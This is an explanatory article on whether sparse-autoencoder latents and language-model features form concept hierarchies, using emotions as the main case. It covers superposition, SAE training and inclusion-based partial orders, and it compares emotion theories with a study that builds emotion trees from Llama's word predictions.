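# Hierarchies among sparse features for related concepts in neural networks, with emotions as the main example

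## Features, sparse autoencoders and theories of emotion

A feature hierarchy is an ordering of the properties that a neural network represents internally, with specific properties under general ones. For example, grief falls under sadness, and sadness under negative emotion. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, represents these properties as numbers. Researchers in interpretability (the field that tries to explain what networks compute) have to work out which properties the numbers encode before they can study how the properties relate. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal numbers of the first, which yields thousands or millions of candidate properties. It is far from obvious that these candidates will form a hierarchy, and there is some reason to suspect that the autoencoder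 itself distorts the ordering.

Emotions are a convenient test case because psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether emotions form a tree, a short list of separate kinds or a continuous plane. Language models learn from text in which people describe what they feel, so each view suggests a different structure that researchers should find inside a model.

### Features as directions

For every token (a word or word fragment) that a language model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. We can picture a list of $d$ numbers as a point $x$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. In language models, the individual entries, called neurons, seem to track one recognisable property only rarely, which makes the activation harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds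 to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Most work therefore looks at directions rather than single neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as "sad" or "written in French" has its own direction $v_j$ in activation space, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the strength with which property $j$ is present. The hypothesis concerns only this last step. Deciding whether a passage is sad may take a good deal of nonlinear computation, but the result enters the activation by plain addition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to an early result on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

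A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, usually along one direction. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues consider several alternatives and lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) acknowledges that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single line. The standard examples are the days of the week and the months, which some language models represent on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), treats even these examples as contested, because several one-directional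 features can also produce a circle when a layer compresses them.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and human text surely contains more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too, which is called interference.

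Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely each one is present. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

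Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case by hand. Two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single dimension; the first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that maps positive numbers to the first feature and negative numbers to the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent at $p = 0.05$ and 57 per cent at $p = 0.3$. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however small $p$ is.

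That example depends on the features being independent. If every text that contains grief also contains sadness, an arrangement with sadness at $+1$ and grief at $-1$ would cancel both features whenever grief occurs. Superposition causes little interference between features that rarely occur together, so it is poorly suited to a parent feature and its child.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to find the directions from the activations alone, without naming any properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by converting the activation into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and then back again:

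$$f = \varphi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The first equation is the encoder. The activation $x$ has $d$ entries and $f$ has $m$, with $m$ much larger than $d$. Each of the $m$ rows of the matrix $W_e$ scores $x$ for one unit, the bias $b_e$ shifts the scores, and the function $\varphi$ is in the simplest version a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The units are the latents of the SAE. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires, and the latents with their decoder directions make up the dictionary. (Many papers subtract $b_d$ from $x$ before encoding. Algebraically this only changes $b_e$.)

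Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

the squared reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $S$, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. Without the penalty, an SAE with plenty of latents could copy $x$ through in any number of ways, none of them informative.

Ideally, one would penalise $L_0$, the number of latents with a nonzero activation. But $L_0$ changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient training can't reduce it. Bricken and colleagues instead penalise $L_1$, the sum of the activations, $\sum_i f_i$. This works tolerably, but it makes the activations too small. If one latent, with a decoder direction of length one, has to account for a component of true size $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$ (for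 $a$ larger than $\lambda/2$). The SAE can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

TopK removes the penalty. Here $\varphi$ keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets $L_0$ directly by choosing $k$. The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which used it for image classification. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4 activations with up to 16 million latents, and found that at equal sparsity it reconstructs activations better than a ReLU with an $L_1$ penalty. Its weakness is that every token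 gets the same number of active latents, however much there is to represent. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. The choice between penalties and hard limits is still open, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) combines the two by adding sparsity penalties to TopK for image models.

All these designs keep the number of active latents small, which matters for hierarchies. A text about grief could activate both a sadness latent and a grief latent, or a single latent that carries the content of both. Sparsity favors the second option because it uses one latent instead of two. This causes feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on inputs where a specific one fires.

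In practice, dictionaries are very sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model released in 2024. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, so the dictionaries missed up to 35 per cent of it.

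### Why a latent may not be a feature

The literature is inconsistent about what to call the units of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call them "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because researchers are still trying to establish whether these units match the network's own features. The distinction matters for hierarchies because a relation between two latents may reflect the SAE's dictionary rather than the network.

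Some latents match nothing. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 per cent of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE is informative. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, which would tell a researcher nothing. Shi and colleagues report a more practical problem, which is that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

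The researcher also chooses the dictionary's width $m$. A wider dictionary may replace a broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), even though the network has not changed. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope paper warns that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features, because many latents probably overlap.

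Researchers use three further tools to check what a direction or a latent stands for. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to labelled activations to predict whether a property is present. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output shifts accordingly. In ablation, they remove a direction or a latent from the activations and see what the model does without it.

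A probe provides weaker evidence than the other two. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties linearly readable, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. They also cite an experiment in which single neurons detected French text in several models. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Probes can also test dictionaries. For each of 61 yes-or-no properties, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable probe to every latent and recorded the best score. A good score shows that some latent tracks the property well. They concede that this test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

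### Rival theories of emotion

That last caveat applies to emotions, because experts disagree about what the natural units of emotion are. The psychologists below were not writing about neural networks, so the predictions drawn from their views are extrapolations.

The best-known tree comes from Shaver and colleagues (1987). *Structure of the Basque emotion lexicon* (Alonso-Arbiol, Shaver and colleagues, 2006) describes how it was built. American participants rated a long list of words by how well each one named an emotion. The researchers put the 135 best-rated words on cards, and a second group of participants sorted the cards into as many piles as they liked. A cluster analysis then grouped the words that most often shared a pile and merged those groups into larger ones. Positive and negative emotions formed the top level. Below them were six groups, which *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion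 Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists with their sizes: love (16 words), joy (33), surprise (3), anger (29), sadness (37) and fear (17). These groups contain smaller clusters. For example, one cluster within sadness includes grief, sorrow, despair and misery, and another includes guilt, loneliness and humiliation.

If text reflects this organisation, a network trained on it should represent emotions as a tree, with a general sadness feature active on texts about grief and texts about guilt. The sorting data support a slightly weaker claim. The word "sadness" is in the same small cluster as "grief", and the larger group containing that cluster is a set of words that the researchers named themselves. People who put two cards in one pile are judging that the words go together, not that grief implies sadness. Cluster analysis also produces a tree from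 any table of similarities, so the tree shape alone doesn't show that emotions form a hierarchy. The theory behind the method, Eleanor Rosch's account of everyday categories, holds that categories such as "bird" or "anger" are fuzzy, with typical and marginal members and no strict conditions for membership. On that view, we should expect some grief not to count as sadness.

Robert Plutchik's wheel also has tiers, but of a different kind. It arranges eight primary emotions in opposed pairs (such as joy and sadness, or fear and anger), grades each by intensity, and treats other emotions as blends of neighbours. Love, for example, is a blend of joy and trust. In a network, a blend would be a child with two parents, so it would need a directed acyclic graph (a set of one-way links without loops) rather than a tree, where each child has only one parent. The sorting data also fit a tree poorly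 in one case, because "compassion" was grouped under love and the similar word "sympathy" under sadness.

Paul Ekman argued that people in all cultures express and recognise a small number of basic emotions, classically anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise. On this theory, we would expect emotion features to form a few well-separated groups, and the levels above those groups to be of little interest. Ekman's list differs from Shaver's in ways that a study of a network could detect. Ekman counts disgust as basic, while Shaver's 1987 tree makes it a minor cluster inside anger. Shaver also counts love as basic, which Ekman's list leaves out. But research on basic emotions relies mainly on facial expressions, so it bears only indirectly on a network trained on text alone.

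James Russell (1980) placed emotions in a continuous plane with two axes, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to agitated). Fear and anger are on separate branches of the tree but close together in the plane, because both are unpleasant and agitated. A network organised this way would have two directions that account for most of the differences between emotions, and no emotion would be the parent of another. Both models separate positive from negative emotions, the tree at its first division and the plane along the valence axis. Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues object that later work by Russell's group chose its emotion words partly with the expected structure in mind, which risks making the result circular. They favour a rival theory, but the objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who chooses a word list before studying a network.

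A sparse autoencoder is a biased test of these theories. Valence is relevant to nearly every emotional sentence, and any sparsity constraint discourages a latent that fires on all of them. Shi and colleagues cite a case, from a counting task, in which a dictionary split a continuous curved representation into discrete pieces. Something similar could happen to a plane of emotions. A researcher might then find a separate latent for each region of the plane and mistake these latents for Ekman's categories.

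Constructionists, most prominently Lisa Feldman Barrett, reject fixed categories of emotion. They hold that people assemble each instance of emotion from bodily feeling and from concepts learned with their language and culture, so "anger" names a varied population of episodes with no common core. The studies that followed the 1987 one give this view some support, but they give the opposing view more. Indonesian speakers produced the same two top-level groups and five of the six groups below them. The sixth, surprise, was missing because it had not qualified as an emotion word. Basque speakers produced the same five and five small positive groups. In Beijing, however, love did not form a separate group, and two extra negative groups appeared, shame and a "sad love" that covered words such as unrequited love and nostalgia.

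Constructionism suggests that the structure of a network's emotion features should depend on the language and contexts of its training text, and that a single direction for anger should fit some contexts badly. A clean tree of emotion features in a model trained mostly on English would not count against constructionism, because constructionists also think that English speakers share a set of concepts. Finding the same tree in models trained separately on Chinese and on Basque would be better evidence against constructionism.

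## What makes one concept more general than another

Two models can share a tree of emotions only if there is a definite rule for placing one emotion under another. The usual rule is inclusion between the sets of inputs to which the concepts apply. In a collection of texts, sadness is more general than grief if every text that expresses grief also expresses sadness, and some texts express sadness without grief.

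*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of sparse autoencoders on the definition of a concept as the class of its instances. Philosophers disagree about whether a concept is this class or exists independently of its instances. Zhang and colleagues choose the class mainly because it fits how researchers already work. Researchers name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the name depends on a set of examples rather than on a vector. Each latent also defines a set, which contains the inputs on which its activation is above zero. Human concepts and latents can then both be treated as sets of inputs, and researchers can count how much they overlap.

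### Inclusion as a partial order

Inclusion is the textbook example of a partial order. As Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, a relation $\le$ on a collection is a partial order if all members $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy three axioms:

1. $x \le x$ (reflexivity).
2. If $x \le y$ and $y \le x$, then $x = y$ (antisymmetry).
3. If $x \le y$ and $y \le z$, then $x \le z$ (transitivity).

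Transitivity makes a hierarchy useful. If grief is under sadness, and sadness is under negative emotion, then grief is a negative emotion, with no separate check needed. Antisymmetry rules out two different concepts that are each more general than the other. A relation that is reflexive and transitive but not antisymmetric is a preorder. Strictly speaking, latents form only a preorder, since two different latents can fire on exactly the same inputs. The order is "partial" because some pairs are incomparable. Loneliness and grief, for example, are incomparable because each can occur without the other.

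The same order can also be described by the conditions that define a concept instead of by its instances. Clark and colleagues define a cannonball as a heavy, black circle. Without the condition "heavy", the definition becomes "black circle", which is more general because it applies to more things. Similarly, one might define grief as sadness with the added condition that it is about a loss.

The set version depends on the sample. If a collection contains no cheerful text about a funeral, "funeral" is a subset of "sadness" in that collection. Some links also satisfy all the axioms but carry no information. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a latent that never fires on the sample, like most of those in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, is formally a child of every other latent. A latent that fires on everything is a parent of every other latent.

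### Kinds, parts, causes and degrees

In everyday use, a hierarchy of concepts is a hierarchy of kinds, in which grief is a kind of sadness and a spaniel is a kind of dog. If one concept is a kind of another, the broader concept includes the narrower one, but inclusion can also hold for other reasons.

Some researchers accept this and define hierarchy broadly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs for images and makes "tennis racket" a child of "tennis" because the presence of the racket typically implies the presence of the sport. A racket is closer to a part of tennis than a kind of tennis, and under this definition either the part or the whole can be the parent. Rackets appear mostly in tennis scenes, so "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket". But nearly every photograph of a whole car shows a wheel, and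 many photographs of wheels show bicycles, so "wheel" is the parent of "car". The direction depends on which concept appears in more places, and has little to do with which is the whole.

Mere association is less of a problem, at least under strict inclusion. Birthdays and cakes often appear together, but each also appears without the other, so neither counts as more general.

Counting how often concepts occur together can fail to distinguish a concept's cause from a more general concept. Suppose that every text expressing grief in some collection also mentions a loss, and that a few texts mention losses nobody minds. The texts expressing grief are then a subset of those mentioning loss, just as they are a subset of those expressing sadness. By that measure, "loss" has as good a claim as "sadness" to be the parent of "grief", even though a loss is an event that causes grief and not a more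 general feeling. Telling the two links apart requires a text that breaks the pattern, such as a story in which a woman is sad and grieves for a brother who is in fact alive, so there is grief without a loss.

Rage could be a distinct kind of anger or just a higher degree of it. Suppose that anger varies on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a text counts as angry above 3 and enraged above 8. Every enraged text is then also an angry text, but the same would be true if rage were a distinct kind of anger, marked by a loss of control, for example. Cut-offs on a single scale always give a chain, in which one concept of any pair includes the other, so rage falls inside anger and anger inside annoyance. Kinds usually have siblings that don't include each other, as resentment and indignation would be under anger. In a network, a difference of degree needs only a larger coefficient on one direction,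 whereas a separate kind needs a further direction for whatever rage adds.

Even the size of an activation is ambiguous. Grandien and colleagues treat it as the strength of the evidence that a concept is present. On that reading, a text about mild but unmistakable irritation could activate an anger latent as strongly as a text about fury.

### Trees, DAGs and lattices

Nostalgia is both pleasant and sad. If we assume this is true of every nostalgic text, then nostalgia has two parents, "pleasant" and "sad", like the blends on Plutchik's wheel. Neither parent includes the other, since some pleasant texts are not sad and many sad texts are not pleasant. A tree allows each concept only one parent, so it would have to leave out one of these links, while a directed acyclic graph (DAG) can keep both.

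A DAG is the natural way to draw a partial order. Ayzenberg (2019), in *Topology of nerves and formal concepts*, notes that any directed graph without loops determines a partial order, in which one element is below another if a path leads from one to the other. The graph only needs links between elements that have no other element between them. Grandien and colleagues prune their graphs this way, so grief would link to sadness but not directly to negative emotion, which it already reaches through sadness.

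A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a join, the lowest element above both, and a meet, the highest element below both. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics also used in data mining, builds a lattice from a table of objects and their attributes. Here is an invented table with five texts as the objects.

| Text | Pleasant | Sad | Nostalgic | Grieving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
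| Wedding toast | yes | | | |
| Letter about childhood summers | yes | yes | yes | |
| Speech at a farewell party | yes | yes | | |
| Diary entry about loneliness | | yes | | |
| Eulogy | | yes | | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects, the extent, with a set of attributes, the intent. The extent contains exactly the objects that have all the attributes in the intent, and the intent contains exactly the attributes that all those objects share. The table has seven formal concepts. The largest pairs all five texts with no attribute, because they share none. Two concepts below it have the three pleasant texts and the four sad texts as their extents. The letter and the farewell speech form another extent, with the intent "pleasant and sad". The letter alone has the intent "pleasant, sad and nostalgic", and the eulogy alone has "sad and grieving". The lowest concept pairs the empty set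 of texts with all four attributes.

No column corresponds to the extent containing the letter and the speech. We might call this concept "bittersweet". It is the meet of pleasant and sad, and it lies between them and nostalgia. A DAG drawn only among the four columns would leave it out.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same construction to SAEs, with inputs as the objects and latents as the attributes. For a human concept $C$, let $f(C)$ be the set of latents that fire on every input in $C$, and let $g(f(C))$ be the set of inputs on which all those latents fire. This is the smallest set containing $C$ that can be formed by intersecting the sets of inputs on which individual latents fire. If it equals $C$, the latents jointly isolate the concept, even if no single latent does. If two human concepts yield the same set, these joint firing patterns do not distinguish them. When $C_1 \subseteq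 C_2$, $f(C_2) \subseteq f(C_1)$, so moving to a more specific concept can add latents but never remove them.

There is some evidence that the tokens in the intersection of two latents, where both fire, share a meaning. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents, from SAEs for the small model Gemma 2 2B, that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. They used another language model to write a short rule describing each pair's shared tokens, then tested the rule on held-out tokens. For 31 per cent of the pairs, the rule had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7. In one pair, one latent fired on names such as Hadrian and Pompeii, the other fired on words for outdated things, and both fired on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". Rules for the tokens on which only one latent of a pair fired did no better than chance.

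The full concept lattice of a real SAE is impractical to list because a dictionary of $d$ latents can have up to $2^d$ formal concepts. A DAG over the latents is smaller and easier to read, but it leaves out intersections that have no latent of their own.

### What a threshold loses

Strict inclusion is too brittle for real data, because one mislabelled text or one token on which a latent fails to fire will break it. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They used 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary as inputs, and their human concepts were mostly facts of spelling, which nest exactly (every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s"). When they required latents to fire on every token of a concept, the more general concept had no usable place in the lattice in 96 per cent of the nested pairs.

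The standard remedy is to accept $b$ as a parent of $a$ when $P(b \mid a)$ is above some threshold. For latents, this probability is the coverage, the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 70 per cent, and Grandien and colleagues use the same conditional probability as one of their scores. The idea of deriving a hierarchy from co-occurrence is older than SAEs. In *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, Sanderson and Croft arranged words and phrases from documents by a type of co-occurrence that they call subsumption. Relaxing the condition to a threshold gives up more than a little precision.

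Consider how the direction of a link comes about. By definition,

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{P(a \wedge b)}{P(a)}, \qquad P(a \mid b) = \frac{P(a \wedge b)}{P(b)} .$$

Both conditional probabilities have the same numerator, $P(a, b)$, so if $a$ and $b$ ever occur together, $P(b \mid a) > P(a \mid b)$ exactly when $P(b) > P(a)$. The more frequent concept is therefore the parent, regardless of what the two concepts mean.

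Suppose that in a collection of memoirs, 300 texts express grief, 200 mention a funeral and 180 do both. Then $P(\text{grief} \mid \text{funeral}) = 0.9$ and $P(\text{funeral} \mid \text{grief}) = 0.6$, so a threshold of 0.8 makes "funeral" a child of "grief". If 200 texts in a collection of local news express grief, 300 mention a funeral and 180 do both, the same threshold makes "grief" a child of "funeral". When the test allows exceptions, the base rates alone determine which concept is the parent. This isn't a problem under strict inclusion, because a set that properly contains another is larger anyway.

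The usual correction for chance cannot show which of two concepts is more general. It divides $P(b \mid a)$ by $P(b)$ so that a very frequent $b$ is not counted as the parent of every other concept, but the result, $P(a \wedge b) / (P(a) P(b))$, is the same in both directions. A graph without loops is also not evidence of a hierarchy. If a researcher always draws links from the rarer concept to the more frequent one, loops are impossible in any data, including noise.

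In practice, frequent latents do collect many children. Zhang and colleagues took about 270,000 latents from their 36 SAEs and, for each one, found the smallest latent that contained at least 70 per cent of its tokens. Of the latents that had such a parent, 87 per cent had a wide one, meaning one active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They then tested samples of about 40 pairs with rules written by a language model. A pair passed if the parent's rule matched the child's tokens and the child's rule did not match the parent's other tokens. Only 3 per cent of pairs with a wide parent passed, compared with 70 per cent of pairs whose parent was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens. The pairs that passed in the second group included latents for Reuters and for CNN under a latent for news media. The samples are small, but the gap is very large. A high $P(b \mid a)$ is therefore some evidence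 that $b$ is more general than $a$ if $b$ is rare, but almost none if $b$ is active on a large share of tokens.

The threshold also costs us transitivity. Let $b$ be a set of 100 sad texts. Let $a$ be 10 nostalgic texts, all of them in $b$, and let $c$ be the other 90 texts in $b$, which are the unpleasant ones. Then

$$P(b \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(c \mid b) = 0.9, \qquad P(c \mid a) = 0 .$$

Any threshold up to 0.9 puts nostalgia under sadness and sadness under unpleasantness, although not a single nostalgic text is unpleasant.

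How much of the guarantee survives depends on the relative sizes. At most $|b|\,(1 - P(c \mid b))$ inputs of $b$ are outside $c$, and in the worst case all of them belong to $a$. Hence

$$P(c \mid a) \;\ge\; P(b \mid a) - \frac{|b|}{|a|}\,\bigl(1 - P(c \mid b)\bigr).$$

If $a$ is entirely inside $b$ and a tenth of its size, $c$ must cover 99 per cent of $b$ for us to be sure that it covers at least 90 per cent of $a$. Small, specific children are the most at risk of falling outside $c$, and they are the concepts we would most like a hierarchy for.

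This undermines the way people draw and read these graphs. In a true partial order, they can safely prune the direct link from grief to negative emotion because the path through sadness implies it. A thresholded relation doesn't guarantee this, so a reader who follows a path upwards may reach an "ancestor" that never occurs with the starting concept. Checking $P(c \mid a)$ for every ancestor, not just every link, would catch the problem.

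### Categories, features and latents

One concept could be more general than another among the world's categories, the model's features, or the latents of an SAE. Among the world's categories, whether grief counts as sadness is a matter of definition or human judgement. Among features, sadness includes grief if the network represents sadness whenever it represents grief. Among latents, sadness includes grief if the sadness latent fires whenever the grief latent does. For latents, we can check inclusion by counting, because a latent is either active or not. But a feature varies continuously in strength, so we have to choose a cut-off for counting it as present before we can test inclusion, and a low enough cut-off for the parent makes any inclusion true.

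The spelling experiment of Zhang and colleagues is useful because the order among the categories is not in dispute. To see what the model represents, they trained a linear probe on activations from the middle of the network. The probe identified the first letter of a token with 95.8 per cent accuracy. But the latent for "b" typically missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the latent for "m" missed a similar group. In the most common type of case, the probe was right on only about 36 per cent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed, compared with 97 per cent of the tokens the latent covered. So a token can clearly belong to a category even when the model represents its membership only weakly.

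The gap between the model and the dictionary is wider. Zhang and colleagues assigned to each concept the smallest latent that fires on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. This latent matched the letter in only 5 per cent of the 936 SAE-letter pairs. More often it fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for the letter "b", so "the letter near the start" would be a fair description of what it detects. The first letter could be read from the activations nearly all the time, so the mismatch comes mostly from the dictionary.

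SAEs preserve the order between concepts less well than the individual concepts. Zhang and colleagues compared 58,104 pairs of a general and a specific concept, counting each pair once per SAE, and only 0.8 per cent kept their nesting among the latents. In 39 per cent of cases, both concepts were matched to the same latent, which preserved the order but lost the distinction between them. In another 29 per cent, neither latent contained the other, and in most of the rest the general concept had no usable latent. As a control, the researchers replaced a two-letter prefix with a random sample of the same size from the items starting with the same letter. Neither latent contained the other in only 1.4 per cent of these cases, compared with 27 per cent for real prefixes.

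The reason is that a prefix tends to have two parents. Tokens that start with "tw" have both a "t" and a "w" near the start, so they fall within the latents for both letters. In one SAE, the "w" latent was smaller and became the latent for "tw", although only 6 per cent of its tokens were in the "t" latent. Unlike the human order, the order among the latents is therefore not a tree. Grouping words by meaning did not help much. In a small set of hand-written English word lists, such as weekdays under "time", 60 per cent of the pairs failed to nest, compared with 13 per cent for random subsets.

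Latents can also form a hierarchy when the data has none. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made up of twelve overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no parent or child among them. The latents' regions around inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring outer clusters, while the regions around outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner ones. A threshold between these two ranges makes the outer clusters children of the inner ones, a hierarchy that comes entirely from the geometry of the latents.

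The SAE's settings also matter. For one design with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of latents active on each token. With 40 active, the latent for a letter fired on 41 per cent of the occasions when a more specific latent did. This rose to 91 per cent with 160 active and 99 per cent with 640. But coverage was so high at 640 because the supposed letter latent had become broad, firing on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

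Some kinds of latent may be unable to represent certain orders of generality. A latent with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and several such latents fire together only on a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of these latents can isolate a concept exactly only if no other inputs lie inside or arbitrarily close to the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. For a child concept, the other inputs most likely to lie there are those that belong to its parent but not to the child. If activations for lonely texts are scattered among those for grieving texts, no set of ReLU latents will fire together on all the grieving texts and nothing else, however many latents the dictionary has.

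With emotions, even the categories are in doubt, so a mismatch between a dictionary and Shaver's tree has at least three possible sources. Suppose a sadness latent does not activate on texts about grief. People may not regard those texts as sad, in which case there is nothing to explain. If they do, one could train a probe for sadness on texts that contain no grief and apply it to the grief texts. If the probe detects sadness, then sadness is readable from the activations and the mismatch comes from the dictionary. If the probe does not detect it, the model may not represent grief as a form of sadness, at least not along a direction shared with other sad texts.

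## Emotion trees built from a model's word predictions

Testing a probe for sadness requires access to a network's activations. A simpler way to look for a hierarchy of emotions is to have the model name the emotion in a text and study the probabilities of the words it might use. Okawa and colleagues took this approach in a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and concluded that language models form emotion trees resembling those of human psychology, and that larger models form more complex trees. Their algorithm is short enough to run by hand on three sentences, which makes it easier to see what a link in a tree means.

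### From sentences to a tree

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences with emotions as diverse as possible. After each sentence they added "The emotion in this sentence is" and gave the text to the model under study, which outputs a probability for every word that could come next. For each sentence, they kept the probabilities of the 100 most probable emotion words from Shaver's list of 135. These probabilities form a matrix $Y$ with one row per sentence and one column per emotion word, where $Y_{na}$ is the probability of word $a$ after sentence $n$.

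From this they compute a "matching matrix",

$$C = Y^{T} Y, \qquad C_{ab} = \sum_n Y_{na} Y_{nb} .$$

The entry $C_{ab}$ is large if the model gives both words a substantial probability after the same sentences. Dividing it by the total of row $a$ gives a score from $a$ to $b$:

$$s(a \to b) = \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} .$$

Word $a$ becomes a child of word $b$ if $s(a \to b)$ is greater than both a threshold $t$ and $s(b \to a)$. Most trees in one set, built with $t = 0.3$, had around 100 links.

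Suppose that there are only three emotion words and three sentences, with these probabilities:

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The entry for joy and optimism is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.33$. With the words in the same order, the whole matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.18 & 0.33 & 0.09 \\ 0.33 & 0.17 & 0 \\ 0.09 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix},$$

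and its rows add up to 1.60, 0.50 and 0.90. The score from optimism to joy is $0.33/0.50 = 0.66$, and the reverse score is $0.33/1.60 = 0.21$. At a threshold of 0.3, optimism therefore becomes a child of joy. Sadness scores only $0.09/0.90 = 0.10$ towards joy, so it stays unconnected.

### Results for four models

Okawa and colleagues ran the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. Larger Llama models produced trees with greater total path length (the sum of the depths of all words in the tree) and greater average depth. The trend held across the thresholds they tried. Average depth is the better evidence, because total path length also rises when a tree gains words without getting deeper.

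To compare the trees with Shaver's groups, the researchers drew the groups as a coloured wheel and measured how far apart each pair of words was on it. They correlated this distance with two distances in the tree. The first is 0 for words in the same cluster and 1 otherwise, and the second is the number of links between the words.

| Model | Tree | Correlation using clusters | Correlation using hops |
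|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | none of substance | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | smallest of the three | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | intermediate | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | largest | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All six correlations are positive and significant, but the 70B model's tree agrees best with the wheel on both measures. The trees therefore keep growing with model size, but their agreement with the wheel does not. In a research note on the website Physics of AI, the same team claims only "partial alignment" with human taxonomies, which fits these results better than the paper's abstract does.

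The comparison also does not test the direction of the links. Reversing a link does not change the number of hops between its two words, and words in the same cluster count as close regardless of which is more general. The correlations are therefore evidence that the trees place related words near each other, but not that parents are more general than their children.

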